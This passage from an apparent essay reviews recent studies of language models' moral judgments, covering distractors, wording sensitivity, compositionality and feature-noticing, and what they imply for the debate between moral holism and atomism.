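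A model's agreement with people about the original dilemmas is also a poor guide to whether it responds to the variations as they do. GPT-4o Mini matched the survey on 65% of the original dilemmas, while OpenHermes 2.5, an older and smaller model, matched it on only 35%. Yet OpenHermes's shifts followed people's more closely for the consequentialist and emotional variations. These comparisons between models are rough because there were only 20 dilemmas.

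None of this is evidence that a reason changed direction. Suppose killing the leader counts 5 against the rescue and saving the hostages counts 4 in favor, for a total of −1. If the hostages are your family, that might be a further reason, counting 2 in favor and bringing the total to +1. The verdict changes, but the original reasons keep their weight and direction, as an atomist would expect.

A test for flipped reasons needs cases in which the same fact should count in opposite directions. For example, someone being your brother is a reason to rescue him, but if you are on a hiring panel, it is a reason not to vote on his application. Sauter and Schirmer instead chose variations they expected to push judgments toward breaking the rule. They acknowledge that changing one factor at a time prevented them from studying how factors interact, and that they included no control edits, which should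 leave the judgment unchanged.

Another of their experiments suggests that the shifts follow a general pattern. They calculated the average change in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, when a variation was added to a dilemma. Adding or subtracting this average change strengthened or weakened the model's response to the same kind of variation in 32 other dilemmas. If the model had handled each dilemma differently, a single average would probably not have worked so well on the others.

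### Combining two acts

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether moral judgments are additive in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* They repeatedly asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which of two people was morally better. In the first round, each person was described by a single act, and the answers were used to rate each of 229 acts, much as chess players are rated from their games. In the second round, each description combined two acts.

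The sum of the two acts' ratings explained 73% of the variation in the combined ratings, but the models didn't simply add the two. They rated people with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong above people with two minor virtues, although the summed ratings were nearly equal on average. This gap appeared in all ten models and averaged 35 points, which on the usual chess scale means the first group would win about 55% of comparisons.

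This is evidence against simple addition, but not against atomism, because a rule can give extreme acts extra weight while still counting every good act in a person's favor and every bad act against them. Berker would call such a rule quasi-additive. The questions were also about which person was better, and someone can use one rule to judge a person's record and another to decide what to do.

### Finding what matters

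People have to notice reasons before they can weigh them. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that most tests don't require a model to pick out the morally relevant details, because a short written dilemma mentions little else. They ran two experiments with six models from 2024 and early 2025. The first used 12 dilemmas from published research, and the second used 12 new stories that mixed relevant details with irrelevant ones.

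In each experiment, nearly 600 people compared pairs of answers without having to settle on a correct verdict. The table compares how well each model and lay people identified the morally relevant features. An estimate of 0 means the two did equally well, and the percentages show how often assessors would be expected to prefer the model's answer.

| Model | Published dilemmas | New stories |
|---|---|---|
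| GPT-4o | +0.33 (58%) | No significant difference |
| o1 | +0.24 (56%) | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | −0.21 (45%) |

On the new stories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash were also worse than lay people at judging how much each feature mattered, with estimates of −0.34 and −0.17. No model differed significantly from lay people at connecting features with reasons or reaching a clear conclusion, so the models were weaker mainly in the earlier steps.

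The new stories contained more irrelevant detail than the published dilemmas, and the models could not have seen them in training. Either difference could explain the weaker results. The lay answers were also better than typical ones, because the researchers chose the best of several for each case. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people on any measure. Philosophical training may not help with such cases, or the assessors, who were not philosophers, may not have rewarded what it adds.

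Particularists put great weight on this skill of noticing what matters, but evidence of the skill doesn't favor their view of how it works. Someone using McKeever and Ridge's checklist would also need it to find the promise or the danger among the other details of a story.

### Wording that should not matter

A change in wording can look like a change in reasons. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 personal conflicts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B.

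Small edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is little more than noise, since the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of conflicts when the same question was repeated. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%. Some of those changes may be reasonable, because there is more reason to doubt a person's own account of a quarrel than a neutral report. The effect of the question's format is harder to defend. Two formats that gave the model instructions and a set of possible verdicts produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. A third format gave the model only the story, and just 35.7% of verdicts stayed the same across all three.

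Unrelated material can also change a model's moral judgments. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short emotional stories, such as one about a foul smell, before moral questions. Unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, over 30% less likely on average to follow a moral rule, even in easy cases. GPT-4.1's answers changed much less, and the stories had no significant effect on its judgments of other people's conduct.

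Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that the way researchers presented the options had distorted earlier results about models' moral preferences. A reversal that appears in only one format is therefore weak evidence of holism. Sauter and Schirmer reduced this problem by averaging over three forms of each question and both orders of the answers.

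### Reasonable verdicts and honest explanations

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 studies and found that 75% compared a model's verdicts with a reference answer, such as people's verdicts, while 41% tested consistency and only 15% tested whether verdicts were reasonable. They object that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions, so there is often no single correct answer to match. They would instead test whether a model reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar cases consistently and makes only reasonable mistakes.

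Both generalists and particularists can accept these standards, but holism makes consistency harder to test. A model can consistently count humor in favor of a remark at dinner and against one during a minute's silence. Researchers who expect the same answer in two cases have to judge for themselves that no difference between the cases matters. They can ask the model to name a difference, as we might ask Maya, but that helps only if the difference it names affected its verdict. According to Snoswell and colleagues, none of the 69 studies investigated whether models' justifications were the actual basis for their verdicts.

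In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car can save only one of two groups. Models that reasoned before choosing appealed more to duties and fairness, while models that chose first and explained afterwards appealed more to consequences. Reasoning first may change how a model decides, or the later explanations may not describe what produced the choice.

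The models also appealed more to consequences when one group was larger. This apparent sensitivity to context doesn't require holism. An atomist would also expect models to appeal to other reasons when the groups are equal, because "save more lives" then favors neither side.

Researchers can try to bypass a model's explanations by examining its internal workings, but this also needs careful controls. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) considers prompts that the model has to complete, such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". A component that changes the answer may respond to the theft and the child, to evaluative judgments of every kind, or only to the word "morally".

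### Models released in 2026

Newer results are more favorable to the models. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) reused a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. When models discussed a sample of these dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 71% against the philosophers' lists and GPT-5.4 scored 68%. When the models wrote such lists themselves, Claude's covered 89% of the philosophers' points and GPT's covered 88%.

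Zhu and Lazar conclude that earlier tests underestimated models because the models weren't asked for everything they could provide. That seems right, but listing considerations is not a very demanding test. Llama 3.2 3B's lists covered 81%, although it scored only 54% when it discussed the dilemmas. A long list of familiar considerations can include most of what a philosopher mentions without showing how each one counts in the particular case.

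Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested whether irrelevant material still degrades models' answers. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then asked again after adding unrelated stories, old conversations or irrelevant details.

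A program scored how similar the two lists were in meaning. The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, whereas lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The added material often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. A much smaller and older model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, did far worse, which shows that the measure can detect failure.

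One version of the test comes close to what holists care about because it added details that might matter morally in other circumstances but did not matter in the case at hand. To pass, a model must not treat a feature as relevant merely because it often is. However, the score averages over a whole list, so one wrongly included detail among ten good ones would hardly lower it. Kilov and colleagues also point out that a model could score perfectly by giving the same generic list every time.

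A test for holism would add cases in which the same detail *should* change the answer. Researchers could put "he is your brother" into a rescue, a hiring decision and a story where it is irrelevant, and measure how it affects the verdict each time. None of the experiments above includes such a set of cases, so they don't show whether current models correctly count the same fact for an action in one situation and against it in another.

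If models reliably treated the same fact as a reason for an act in one context and against it in another, even in new cases and under different wordings, their judgments would vary as holists say reasons do. They might still follow a short rule, such as "family ties count in favor of helping someone, except when your role requires you to be impartial". To find out, researchers could look for rules that fit the reversals in half of the cases and test whether those rules predict the reversals in the other half.
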